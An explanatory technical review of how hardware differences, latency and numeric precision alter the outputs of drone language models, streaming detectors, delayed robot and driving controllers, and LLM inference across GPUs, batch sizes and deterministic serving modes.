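In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer could test language models for drones on an ordinary Mac before trying them on the small computer a drone would carry. UAVBench is a set of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about drone missions, each with seven options. The researchers ran two models on a Mac with an M2 Pro chip and on a Qualcomm RB3, a development board for robotics. Each model used the same 4-bit file and prompts on both machines, with greedy decoding. One question was too long to run and was counted as wrong on both, which left 1,999.

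| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | LFM2 2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the Mac | 41.10% | 69.30% |
| Accuracy on the board | 41.05% | 68.30% |
| Changed answers, out of 1,999 | 56 | 224 |
| Right only on the Mac | 13 | 79 |
| Right only on the board | 12 | 59 |
| Wrong on both, with different answers | 31 | 86 |

Neither fall in accuracy was statistically significant, but LFM2 gave a different answer to about one question in nine.

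The researchers first checked whether the changes were random. For each model, they took 20 questions whose answers differed between machines and 20 whose answers did not, and ran them three times on each machine. Every disagreement recurred in every repetition, and each machine produced identical scores for the seven answer letters every time, so these changes were not random.

Michelson and colleagues then checked the inputs. The prompts matched, but software converts a prompt into numbers called token IDs before the model reads it, and two programs could do this differently or wrap the question in slightly different instructions. The researchers therefore saved the token IDs and fed the same ones to both machines. The two machines' answers still differed, and on all 40 questions the board gave the same answer as in the normal run.

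This is the opposite of the phone result, where the difference disappeared once every phone had the same pixels. The two results are compatible because the studies changed different things. All five phones ran the same app on processors of the same general family, so they may well have been doing nearly the same arithmetic. The Mac and the board had different GPUs and ran their models through different interfaces for GPU programs, Apple's Metal on the Mac and the more widely used OpenCL on the board. Their kernels also differed, so the 224 changes can't be attributed to the chip alone. Michelson and colleagues did not trace the changes to a particular kernel or rounding step.

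Software alone can cause this kind of change. Ding (2026), in *JET*, ran language models on a single NVIDIA GPU through two interfaces, CUDA and Vulkan, with the same program and model files. Switching the interface changed 16, 12 and 14 of 570 general-knowledge answers for three models (2% to 3%). Turning off individual Vulkan features, such as fp16 arithmetic support, also changed some results. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, 2.8% of answers differed between the Mac and the board, which is about the same effect as switching the interface on one GPU. For LFM2, 11.2% differed, and nobody has yet explained why it was so much more sensitive.

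Sometimes the board can't run the file the way the Mac does. Michelson and colleagues also tested H2O Lightning 4B, a model that gives a probability for each option. The RB3's software limits each block of GPU memory to 256 MiB, and one of the model's tables takes up about 497 MiB, so the table had to stay with the board's main processor, which did part of the computation.

### Why equal scores can hide many changes

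Suppose a test has n questions. Let b be the number that only the first machine gets right, c the number that only the second gets right, and d the number that both get wrong in different ways. Then

difference in accuracy = (b − c) / n

share of answers changed = (b + c + d) / n

Gains and losses cancel in the first formula and add up in the second. For LFM2, b − c is 20, while b + c + d is 224. The contrast is greater in Ding's largest comparison, where one model answered 14,042 questions through each interface. Its scores, 11,601 and 11,595, differed by six, but 328 of its answers changed.

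With two environments, Cidon and colleagues measure instability as (b + c) / n, which leaves out d. By that measure, LFM2's instability is 6.9%, although 11.2% of its answers changed.

Flips often cancel out because they tend to occur at small margins, where the answer can go either way. On most of the unstable photos, the phone classifier's confidence was low, and about the same whether it was right or wrong. On the others, it was very confident about one phone's photo and unsure about another's.

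A developer choosing between models can mostly ignore these changes. LFM2 scored far above Qwen2.5 1.5B on both machines, so testing on the Mac was enough to pick the better one. However, two models are a small sample, and a one-point drop could reverse the ranking of models with closer scores. The owner of a single phone is also unlikely to notice the changes, because they don't see what another phone would have answered.

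The changes matter when someone has checked particular answers on one machine and relies on them on another. LFM2 answered 1,386 questions correctly on the Mac but got 79 of those (5.7%) wrong on the board. At that rate, an engineer who saw the model pass 50 similar scenarios on the Mac could expect it to fail about three of them on the drone.

A change from one wrong answer to another can matter too. One UAVBench question describes a drone searching a grid near an airport in strong wind, with poor satellite positioning and a 30% battery reserve. Its wrong answers include returning to base immediately, which is cautious, and climbing to 180 metres, which breaks the 150-metre height limit. Both score zero, so a model that switched from the first to the second would keep the same benchmark score.

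A system that acts on a model's probabilities can behave differently on different hardware even when the model's preferred answer stays the same. H2O Lightning got 80 of 100 questions right on both machines and gave the same answer to 97. But on 32 questions, the probability of at least one option differed by more than 0.01, and the largest difference was 0.17. If a drone acts only when the probability is above 0.5, a difference of that size could make it act on one machine and wait on the other.

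## Perception and control on a slower or faster computer

Two computers that produce identical answers can still fly a drone differently if one of them takes longer, because the world moves while a model computes. An object travelling at 10 metres a second is 0.5 metres further on after 50 milliseconds and 2 metres further on after 200. If the position was correct when the camera took the picture, its error on arrival is

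e = vΔ

where v is the object's speed and Δ is the latency, the time between the picture and the answer. Much of Δ depends on the computer.

A detector's result also becomes more out of date after it arrives, because the system keeps using it until the next one is ready. If the detector takes 200 ms to process each picture and then starts on a newly captured one, the result in use is always between 200 and 400 ms old. An object moving at 10 m/s is then 2 to 4 metres from its reported position.

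Ordinary accuracy tests don't measure how a slower computer affects perception and control. The tester runs the model on recorded images and compares each answer with the image it came from, so a slower computer only makes the test take longer.

### Scoring an answer when it arrives

Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed a test that takes the delay into account. A recorded video plays at its normal speed of 30 frames per second while the detector works on as many frames as it can. At the time of every frame, the benchmark takes the detector's latest finished output and compares it with where the objects are at that moment. Let yᵢ be the true positions at time tᵢ, and let the detector finish output ŷⱼ at time sⱼ. The test compares

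yᵢ with ŷⱼ, where j is the latest output for which sⱼ < tᵢ.

Every detector takes some time to run, so its answer for frame i must come from an earlier frame. If the detector is slow, the same old output is compared with many successive frames.

The score is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding objects without adding false ones. A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough. The overlap is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. For two equal boxes of width w, one of them shifted sideways by d, it is

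(w − d) / (w + d).

A required overlap of 50% therefore allows a shift of up to one third of the box's width, and 75% allows up to one seventh. AP averages the results over thresholds from 50% to 95%, so a short delay can sharply lower the score for a small, fast object and barely affect the score for a large, slow one.

Li and colleagues tested detectors on video from a car driving in two US cities. Hybrid Task Cascade, an accurate but slow detector, scored 38.0 offline. On a GTX 1080 Ti GPU it took 700 ms per frame, and its streaming score was 6.2. On a faster V100 it took 338 ms per frame, and its streaming score was 8.2. The V100 test also moved image preparation from the main processor to the GPU, so the faster chip accounts for only part of the gain.

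The fastest detector, RetinaNet on images shrunk to a fifth of their width and height, also did badly. It finished within one frame interval on the 1080 Ti but scored only 6.0, and it found almost no small or medium-sized objects. The best detector on that GPU was Mask R-CNN at half resolution, which took 57 ms and scored 12.0. On the V100, the same setting scored 12.6, but three-quarters resolution scored 13.0. An engineer who tuned the system on one GPU would therefore have picked the wrong resolution for the other.

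Li and colleagues predicted the effect of the V100 without using one. They recorded how long Mask R-CNN took on the 1080 Ti, shortened the times to match a GPU that was 16% faster, and simulated the test. The simulation gave a score of 12.652, and the real V100 gave 12.645. This is an easy way to estimate the effect of speed, but it assumes that the new chip changes only the timing of the model's outputs.

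### Rankings that reverse on a slower GPU

The same pattern appears in newer systems that use several cameras to locate objects in three dimensions. *QD-BEV* (2023) compared three sizes of one such model, BEVFormer, using a precision score from 0 to 1. The small, medium and large versions scored 0.253, 0.370 and 0.416 offline, but 0.228, 0.249 and 0.136 in streaming, so the large version went from best to worst. A quantized large version, with 4-bit weights, scored slightly lower than the original offline (0.406) but much higher in streaming (0.337), because its extra speed outweighed the small loss of accuracy.

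Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, ran several models on a powerful GPU, the RTX 3090, and on an older and much slower one, the GTX 1060:

| Model | Frames per second, RTX 3090 | Streaming score, RTX 3090 | Frames per second, GTX 1060 | Streaming score, GTX 1060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | 26.1 | 0.391 | 6.4 | 0.368 |
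| BEVDepth | 8.6 | 0.323 | 1.4 | 0.226 |
| BEVFormer | 2.4 | 0.310 | 0.3 | 0.074 |
| BEVDet | 12.6 | 0.289 | 3.3 | 0.254 |
| FCOS3D | 1.7 | 0.208 | 0.3 | 0.051 |

BEVFormer beat BEVDet on the faster GPU but scored less than a third as much on the slower one. At 0.3 frames per second, BEVFormer produces an answer about every three seconds, and a car moving at 10 metres a second travels more than 30 metres in that time. StreamPETR held up best, but Peng and colleagues retrained it for the frame rate of each GPU, so its two scores come from different sets of weights.

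How much a delay reduces a detector's accuracy depends on what is moving. Sen, Cottereau and colleagues (2026), in *Bend the Clock*, tested detectors for event cameras, in which each pixel reports a change in brightness as it happens. These cameras react within microseconds, but the detectors need tens of milliseconds. The researchers applied the same 33.3 ms delay in every test. This lowered the average precision (AP) of a detector called RVT from 47.39 to 43.17 on driving scenes, from 46.82 to 26.88 on small drones and from 38.41 to 1.94 on birds and insects. None of the three other standard detectors scored above 2.25 on the birds and insects.

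### Constant delay, jitter and dropped frames

A constant delay is the easiest to correct, because the model can predict where everything will be when its answer is ready. Li and colleagues did this with a Kalman filter, a standard method that estimates each object's velocity and moves its box forward. The filter took less than 2 ms and raised their best score on the 1080 Ti from 13.0 to 16.7. Because it reduced the error caused by delay, a slower setting with sharper images then scored highest, at 17.8.

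A model can also learn to predict ahead. *StreamYOLO* (2022) combined a fast detector with prediction of the future, and reached 42.3 on the same driving videos with larger images. Much of the difference from 17.8 comes from elsewhere, since Li and colleagues did no training on these videos at all. Sen and colleagues give a fairer comparison. They trained their detector, ChronoFuse, on the positions of objects 33.3 ms after its last input, and compared it with a Kalman filter at the same delay:

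| Objects | RVT, no delay | RVT, 33.3 ms delay | RVT with Kalman filter | ChronoFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road users | 47.39 | 43.17 | 45.55 | 46.20 |
| Small drones | 46.82 | 26.88 | 39.98 | 44.99 |
| Birds and insects | 38.41 | 1.94 | 7.91 | 20.95 |

ChronoFuse performs worse when objects move a different distance between input and output than they did in training. Sen and colleagues played the drone recordings at up to four times normal speed and kept the delay at 33.3 ms. The score fell from 44.88 at normal speed to 5.57 at fourfold speed. Training on a mixture of speeds raised the fourfold-speed score to 23.21 but lowered the normal-speed score by about 3 points. An object's displacement is vΔ, so quadrupling its speed has the same effect on displacement as quadrupling the delay. A much slower computer would therefore probably cause a similar drop.

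Jitter is variation in the delay from one frame to the next. In *Transtreaming*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024) found that one detector on one RTX 4080 took 15 to 31 ms, depending on the workload. *DaDe* (2022) timed StreamYOLO in three settings and found average delays of 23.5, 40.1 and 63 ms, with maximums of 69, 87 and 121 ms. At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 33 ms. In the first setting, the average delay was shorter than this interval, but the slowest frame took more than two intervals, so the prediction of a model that always predicts one frame ahead would have been out of date.

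Zhang and colleagues deal with jitter by predicting several future frames at once. Their software estimates the current delay from recent runs, selects which future times to predict, and releases the prediction for each time when that time arrives.

Holding a prediction until the moment it describes could also matter on a faster computer. Suppose a model predicts 33 ms ahead, but a new chip finishes in 10 ms and the software uses the answer immediately. The software is then using the prediction 23 ms too early, which places an object moving at 10 metres a second 0.23 metres ahead of its true position. This is a calculation rather than a recorded failure, and an engineer who knows about the problem can easily fix it.

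When a computer can't keep up with incoming frames, it is better to drop some, leaving them unprocessed, than to let them queue. If frames arrive every 33 ms and each takes 50 ms to process, a program that processes all of them falls steadily behind. After 10 seconds it has received 300 frames and finished 200, so it is working on an image more than 3 seconds old. *Robot Object Detection and Tracking Based on Image–Point Cloud Instance Matching* describes a vehicle test, with a laptop as the onboard computer, in which the queue held only one image. Each new image replaced the one that was waiting, so the delay could not build up.

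Leaving the computer idle for a moment can sometimes make a detector's output more current. Suppose a detector takes 60 ms per frame and finishes its first at 60 ms. The latest available picture is from 33 ms. If the detector starts on it immediately, the output is ready at 120 ms and is 87 ms old. If it waits 7 ms for the next picture, the output is ready at 127 ms but is only 60 ms old. Li and colleagues' rule for when to wait raised the score on the 1080 Ti from 12.0 to 13.0.

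### When the late answer is a steering command

If a model steers a vehicle, its late answers also affect the pictures that the camera takes next. Many driving models learn by imitation, from recordings that pair each picture with a human driver's action. This training assumes that the current picture determines the right action. With a delay of d steps, however, the vehicle's present state s(t) depends on the old state and on every action a since then:

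s(t) = F(s(t − d), a(t − d), …, a(t − 1)).

A model that receives only the old picture has no information about what the car has done since. Two cars could have taken identical pictures 200 ms ago and now need opposite corrections, because one of them has already turned.

A simplified example shows how this can make a good controller unstable. A car is 1 metre to the right of the lane's centre, and at each step its controller removes half of the measured offset. Without a delay, the offset shrinks to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 metres. If each measurement is two steps old, the same controller keeps correcting an offset that it has already removed. The car swings to 0.75 metres on the left, then to 0.56 on the right, and slowly settles. If the measurements are three steps old, it swings to 1.25 metres on the left and then 1.5 on the right, and the swings keep growing until the car crashes.

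Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *PLM-Net*, describe similar behaviour in a simulated car that steers from camera images. When the images are delayed, the car stays in its lane on a straight road, where old and new images require the same steering. At the first curve, it drives straight for too long. It then zigzags, even on later straight stretches, because the first mistake leads to unfamiliar views and further mistakes.

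Their remedy leaves the original driving model unchanged and adds a second network, which predicts the steering angles that the first would choose after several fixed delays. The software measures the actual delay and interpolates between these angles. For example, if the model would steer 2 degrees now and 5 degrees after 0.15 seconds, then for a measured delay of 0.10 seconds the software chooses

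2 + (0.10 / 0.15) × (5 − 2) = 4 degrees.

This reduced the average steering error by up to 62% for constant delays and up to 78% for varying ones. These results come from a simulator in which the car kept a fixed speed and the software knew the exact delay because the researchers had injected it. The interpolation covers only the range of delays chosen in advance, so a computer with longer delays would need a new second network.

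### Robots that plan several actions at once

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), these models typically take tens to hundreds of milliseconds to run, which is too slow to compute each movement separately. Each run therefore predicts a chunk, a sequence of future actions.

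The simplest approach is to carry out part of a chunk, stop, and compute the next one. The robot then stands idle during every computation, and a slower computer makes the pauses longer. In asynchronous execution, the robot continues with the old chunk while the model computes the new one. This removes the pauses, but the new chunk comes from an old picture. The delay in control steps is

d = ⌊δ / Δt⌋,

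where δ is the computing time, Δt is the length of a control step, and the brackets mean rounding down. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports a computing time of 80 ms on an RTX 4090. For a robot that receives a command every 20 ms, that would be a delay of four steps.

*JEPA-Tuner* (2026) works through an example with this delay, in which each chunk has 12 actions and the robot carries out 8 of them. The model starts from the picture taken at step 5 and plans actions 5 to 16. By the time the model finishes, the robot has already carried out actions 5 to 8 from the old chunk, so the robot should skip these in the new chunk and continue with 9 to 16. The chunk is just long enough for the 4 skipped actions and the 8 used ones. On a slightly slower computer, with a delay of five steps, the robot would be one action short.

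Skipping the outdated actions fixes the timing, but the two chunks may still follow different plans, such as passing an obstacle on opposite sides. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) notes that jumping directly from one plan to the other can require an acceleration far outside the training data. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that these jumps visibly worsen the robot's performance.

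Most remedies give the model the information that the old picture lacks:

- *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* fixes the actions that the robot will carry out during the computation, and has the model fill in the rest of the chunk to match.
- *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* also supplies the model with the pending actions. The supplied sequence must be at least as long as the computation.
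- *VLASH* (2025) adds the pending movements to the robot's measured position, so that the model plans from where the robot will be. If the robot is at s₁ and will make movements a₁ and a₂, the model receives s₁ + a₁ + a₂.
- *RAVEL* (2026) keeps refining the actions that are still waiting, and updates the slow image-processing part separately.

The estimate in *VLASH* covers the robot's own position but not anything else that moves. If somebody pushes the cup away during the computation, the robot will still reach for where the cup was.

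Another approach is to simulate the delay during training, so that the model learns to continue from actions that are already fixed. This requires no extra computation on the robot. However, the delays in training have to resemble those of the final system, which can depend as much on the network connection as on the chip. *SmolVLA* (2025) suggests running the model on a remote server, which could help robots with weak computers, but *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that communication adds to the delay. If a robot's own computer needs 150 ms, and a server needs 80 ms plus 100 ms for the connection, moving to the server's faster chip would increase the delay by 30 ms.

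### Models that divide time into steps

A change of speed can also alter the model's internal calculation. Suppose one unit of a network keeps 90% of its stored value at every step. At one step every 10 ms, it keeps 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, after 100 ms. If a slower computer manages a step only every 20 ms, the unit keeps 0.9⁵, or 59%. Neither the weights nor the scene has changed, but the network now has a longer memory. The designer can prevent this by making the factor depend on the elapsed time Δt:

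0.9^(Δt / 10 ms).

This gives 0.81 for a step of 20 ms, and the total after 100 ms is 35% again.

Peng and colleagues found a related problem in detectors that combine the current picture with earlier ones. Models trained at a fixed frame rate became less accurate when the interval between frames changed, even before the delay in their answers had any effect. The researchers' own model uses a version of the elapsed-time correction above, and they trained it with randomly varied frame intervals. On a Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles, it scored 0.353, compared with 0.327 without any adjustment of the earlier information for elapsed time.

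An event camera's signal has no frames, so any division into time steps is a choice made in software. Most software groups the events into time bins, for example of 10 ms each. An event at 9.99 ms then goes into the first bin and one at 10.01 ms into the second, so a small timing error can change the input. If timestamps can be off by up to 0.1 ms and events are spread evenly, about 2% of them are close enough to an edge to switch bins. *Learning Without Clocks* cites evidence that two common kinds of event detector lose much of their accuracy when the input frequency differs from the one in training. The paper's network updates at each event and uses the exact time since the last one. Cutting the stream into packets of different sizes changed none of the network's predictions.

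How much of the stream a model has received also affects its accuracy. *Learning Without Clocks* also trained a spiking network to recognise hand gestures. After training on whole clips, the network classified 83 of 99 clips correctly when it received each clip in full, but only 17 when it received just the first 200 ms. A network of the same design, trained on clips of many lengths, classified 77 correctly from the first 200 ms.

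The same experiments include the October 2026 comparison in which a spiking network changed its prediction on 11 of 99 clips between two GPUs. Both GPUs received the clips divided into identical steps, so the faster one had no advantage and the changes were not a timing failure. Across the 11 clips, 27 predictions changed, and the largest difference in any logit was 0.18. The researchers inferred that rounding was the cause, and repeating the comparison at higher precision would help to test this.

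## Language models on different GPUs, GPU counts and batch sizes

The GPU can affect a language model's answer, even though the answer doesn't go out of date while a slow GPU computes it, as a drone's picture of its surroundings does. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gave four models the same problems in twelve hardware configurations, which combined two types of NVIDIA GPU (the A100 and the L40S), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 problems. They tested every configuration in bf16, fp16 and fp32. The models used greedy decoding, so no random choices were involved.

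Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answer more directly. The problems came from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students; MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems; and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks.

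In bf16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by up to 9% in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in response length. These headline figures seem to be standard deviations, because the gap between the best and worst configurations was larger. Its scores on the A100s alone were:

| Configuration | AIME, bf16 | AIME, fp32 | MATH500, bf16 | MATH500, fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPUs, batch of 8 | 46.7% | 43.3% | 87.0% | 86.8% |
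| 2 GPUs, batch of 16 | 46.7% | 43.3% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| 2 GPUs, batch of 32 | 36.7% | 43.3% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| 4 GPUs, batch of 8 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 85.4% | 86.8% |
| 4 GPUs, batch of 16 | 53.3% | 43.3% | 88.6% | 86.6% |
| 4 GPUs, batch of 32 | 46.7% | 43.3% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the bf16 scores ranged from 11 problems solved to 16. The spread was wider on four L40S GPUs, where scores at the three batch sizes had a standard deviation of 13.5 points. The best and worst of those runs were therefore seven or eight problems apart. A model with an independent 50% chance of solving each problem would have a standard deviation of about 9 points.

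On MATH500, each problem counts for 0.2 points, and the bf16 scores differed by at most 3.2 points. The hard part of LiveCodeBench has 123 problems, but the model solved only 6 to 9 of them on the A100s, so solving one more would raise its score by more than a tenth of its previous value.

### What the number format changes

Yuan and colleagues also counted the problems for which the twelve configurations did not all produce exactly the same text. On MATH500 the shares were:

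| Model | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 100% | 87.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.2% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.6% | 36.0% | 9.2% |

fp16 helped the two direct models much more than the two reasoning models, which write longer answers and so have more opportunities to diverge. On the medium LiveCodeBench problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.28 points in bf16, 2.21 in fp16 and 0.44 in fp32. The lengths of its answers to the same problem had an average standard deviation of 8,893 tokens in bf16, 8,027 in fp16 and 548 in fp32. Even fp32 is not a guarantee, since 24% of this model's answers to the hard programming problems still diverged.

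The number format had a much larger effect than the type of GPU. As the batch size and number of GPUs changed, the probability of the model's preferred token on AIME had an average standard deviation of 0.0042 on the A100 and 0.0038 on the L40S in bf16. In fp16 the figures were 0.0007 and 0.0006. These figures measure the variation within each GPU type, not how much the probabilities change when an engineer replaces an A100 with an L40S.

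The large swings in accuracy come from scoring a single greedy answer per problem. Yuan and colleagues also had the models generate 64 answers to each AIME problem, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, and averaged the scores. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then scored between 54.2% and 55.2% across six configurations in bf16, and between 53.4% and 55.6% in fp32. Changing the configuration therefore had little effect on the model's average accuracy, but a large effect on which problems it solved in a single attempt.

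A company that compares two models by running each once on AIME with greedy decoding could easily pick the wrong one, even if both runs use the same hardware. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting the GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size with every published score. This would make scores easier to reproduce, but averaging over many answers is a better way to tell which model is stronger.

### One changed token alters everything after it

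A single changed token is enough to make two runs diverge, because each run generates the rest of its text from what it has already written. If one run begins a solution with "Let x" and the other with "Suppose", the first may set up an equation while the second tries examples.

Suppose each token has an independent chance p of flipping. The chance of at least one flip in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

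If p is 0.01%, this is about 1% for an answer of 100 tokens and 9.5% for 1,000 tokens. For 10,000 tokens it is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

A tester who tried only short answers would rarely see a problem that affects most long ones.

Actual rates in bf16 are much higher than 0.01%. On MATH500, the twelve bf16 answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B first differed at token 65 on average, which corresponds to roughly a 1.5% chance per token that at least one answer departs from the rest. The average was token 395 in fp16, and token 1,826 in fp32 among the few answers that diverged at all. The independence assumption is a simplification, because some answers contain more near-ties than others.

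Changing how many problems a model receives at once can change its text without changing its final answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent a server 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, first 8 at a time, then 64, then all at once, otherwise keeping the server's normal settings. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems but the final answer on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16.

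These problems are easy for the two models, which got about 94% of them right. If a model answers a problem correctly on a fraction p of its possible chains, the chance that exactly one of two independent chains is correct is 2p(1 − p), which is about 4% when p is 0.98 and 50% when p is 0.5. Hardware changes therefore affect the score most on problems at the limit of a model's ability, and AIME has many of these for a model with 7 billion parameters.

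### Why a server's answers vary with its load

In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab argued that a language model's ordinary forward pass is repeatable. If a server receives exactly the same requests, grouped in the same way, it produces exactly the same outputs. The lab therefore rejected many engineers' assumption that models give varying answers because a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order.

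The batch size depends on how many other requests the server is handling, which a user can't control. The same prompt can therefore get one answer when the server is quiet and another when it is busy. Servers that use CPUs or TPUs have the same problem.

Batch invariance can be written as a condition on the server's output F. Let x be one request and B everything about the batch around it, including the other requests and the position of x among them. The server is batch-invariant if

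F(x; B) = F(x; B′) for all B and B′.

*CoRun* (2026) points out that this is a stronger requirement than getting the same result every time from a batch of one fixed size. A program can pass the fixed-size test thousands of times and still give a different answer when another user's request joins the batch.

Thinking Machines Lab achieved batch invariance by rewriting the three kinds of operation in a language model that add up long lists of numbers.

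Normalization divides the numbers that represent a token by the square root of their average square. The usual kernel assigns each token to one processor core, which adds the squares in a fixed order. When a batch is too small to occupy every core, a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores, which changes the order of addition. The batch-invariant kernel never splits the sum. This leaves some cores idle on small batches, but those batches take little time anyway.

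The simplest solution for matrix multiplication is to use one kernel with one tile size for every batch. The kernel must also use only one tensor-core instruction, because instructions for different tile sizes can add numbers in different orders internally. Thinking Machines Lab's version was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library.

Attention is harder to make consistent. It combines information from all the earlier tokens in a text, and the server caches data about those tokens to avoid recomputing it. Suppose a kernel handles tokens in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it processes the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the first and two for the second, so it adds up five partial results. If all 128 tokens are new, it adds up only four, so the sum is grouped differently for the same text. The remedy is to put the new tokens into the cache before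 the calculation starts, so that the layout is always the same.

Attention over a long text also needs several cores to be fast. A normal kernel might divide 1,000 cached tokens into four sections of 250 when four cores are free, or two sections of 500 when two are. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the section size instead of the number of sections. With a size of 256, the sections contain 256, 256, 256 and 232 tokens, however many cores are free.

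With all three changes in place, Thinking Machines Lab asked its test question 1,000 times again and got one text instead of 80.

### What repeatable answers cost

The first version of the batch-invariant kernels was slow. Thinking Machines Lab used Qwen3-8B to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on a server with one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the default settings of vLLM, a widely used inference engine, and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant kernels. Improving the attention kernel cut the time to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than with the default settings.

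Developers of inference engines soon built the method into their products. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, another popular engine. In one test, LMSYS sent prompts of different lengths, all taken from the same long text, in random batches. In 50 trials, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always gave the same output for a given prompt. The deterministic mode slowed workloads of 256 requests by an average of 34% with the two faster attention kernels.

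SGLang's deterministic mode also works when the model chooses tokens at random. Each request carries a seed, a number that the software uses to generate random noise. The software adds this noise to the logits and picks the token with the highest result. Because the noise depends on the seed and not on the rest of the batch, the same request always gets the same random choices.

vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation describes a similar mode, which runs on recent NVIDIA GPUs and on some AMD and Intel accelerators. It is still a beta feature. Both companies' GPUs and NVIDIA's can give stable answers under a changing load, but the documentation doesn't promise that an AMD GPU will give the same answer as an NVIDIA one.

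The slowdown can be much greater than 34% with larger models and live traffic. Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama-3.1-70B on four H100 GPUs and measured the time per output token. SGLang's deterministic mode took between 1.6 and 6.3 times as long as its normal mode, depending on the workload, and vLLM's took between 2.8 and 10.3 times as long. Some of the largest slowdowns came from runs where requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could handle them, so the queue kept growing.

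Most of this loss appears to be avoidable. Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results change when the engine switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the settings that determine the choice of kernel before the server starts, using whichever are fastest for the expected traffic. It took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the normal mode. The chosen settings can be slow if the traffic changes. In the worst case, settings tuned for short chats took 4.2 times as long on long documents as settings tuned for those documents.

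Other systems control the batch or check the output:

- *CoRun* pads each batch with empty entries to a fixed size, so that the engine has no reason to switch kernels.
- *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens with the fast kernels, then replays them in a fixed arrangement and discards any that don't match. Only requests that need repeatable answers pay for the check. With batch-invariant kernels, by contrast, a single such request slowed the whole batch and cut throughput by 56%.
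- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes batch-invariant kernels written for that model and calls their overhead minimal.

Xin and colleagues adapted LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and compared it with Detent. LLM-42's median response time was 15% to 20% longer than Detent's when 2% of requests needed repeatable answers, and four to five times as long when all of them did.

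Deterministic inference makes answers repeatable, but not more accurate. On GSM8K, SGLang's deterministic mode scored 93.6% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, and its normal mode scored between 93.7% and 94.0%. On a small benchmark such as AIME, a deterministic server could reproduce an unusually lucky or unlucky score every time. Deterministic inference is mainly useful for finding faults and reconstructing past answers. If an engineer changes a prompt and the output changes, a deterministic server rules out another user's request as the cause. Some forms of reinforcement learning also need determinism, because the results of the training program and the inference engine have to match bit for bit.

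### Changing the number of GPUs

A model that is too large or slow for one GPU can run on several through tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds part of every weight matrix. For some matrices, each GPU computes complete entries of the result, so the number of GPUs has no effect. For others, each GPU computes only part of every sum, and the GPUs add their partial sums. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the order of addition on each GPU, but changing the number of GPUs still changes how the terms are grouped.

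One GPU might add eight terms, a to h, from left to right. Two GPUs would compute a + b + c + d and e + f + g + h, and then add the two results.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, found that changing only the number of GPUs moved Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME by over 4%. Their remedy is to add in pairs, like the rounds of a knockout tournament:

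((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h)).

One GPU can do all of these additions. With two GPUs, each computes one of the two large brackets, and with four, each computes one pair. The grouping is the same in every case, so the result is too. Zhang and colleagues combined this method with batch-invariant kernels and got bit-identical results on one, two, four and eight GPUs. Each GPU must also add its own share in pairs, which means replacing the matrix multiplication kernels as well as the communication between GPUs.

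### Agreement between different types of GPU

None of these methods guarantees that an A100 and an H100 will produce the same text. Thinking Machines Lab notes that its results can change with the GPU or the software version, and Xin and colleagues limit their guarantee to a single deployment. *BlockLock* (2026), which also fixes the shape of the batch, guarantees identical logits only for fixed hardware, software versions and precision. An engineer could turn on deterministic mode, move the model to a new type of GPU and get a repeatable answer that differs from the answer on the old GPU.

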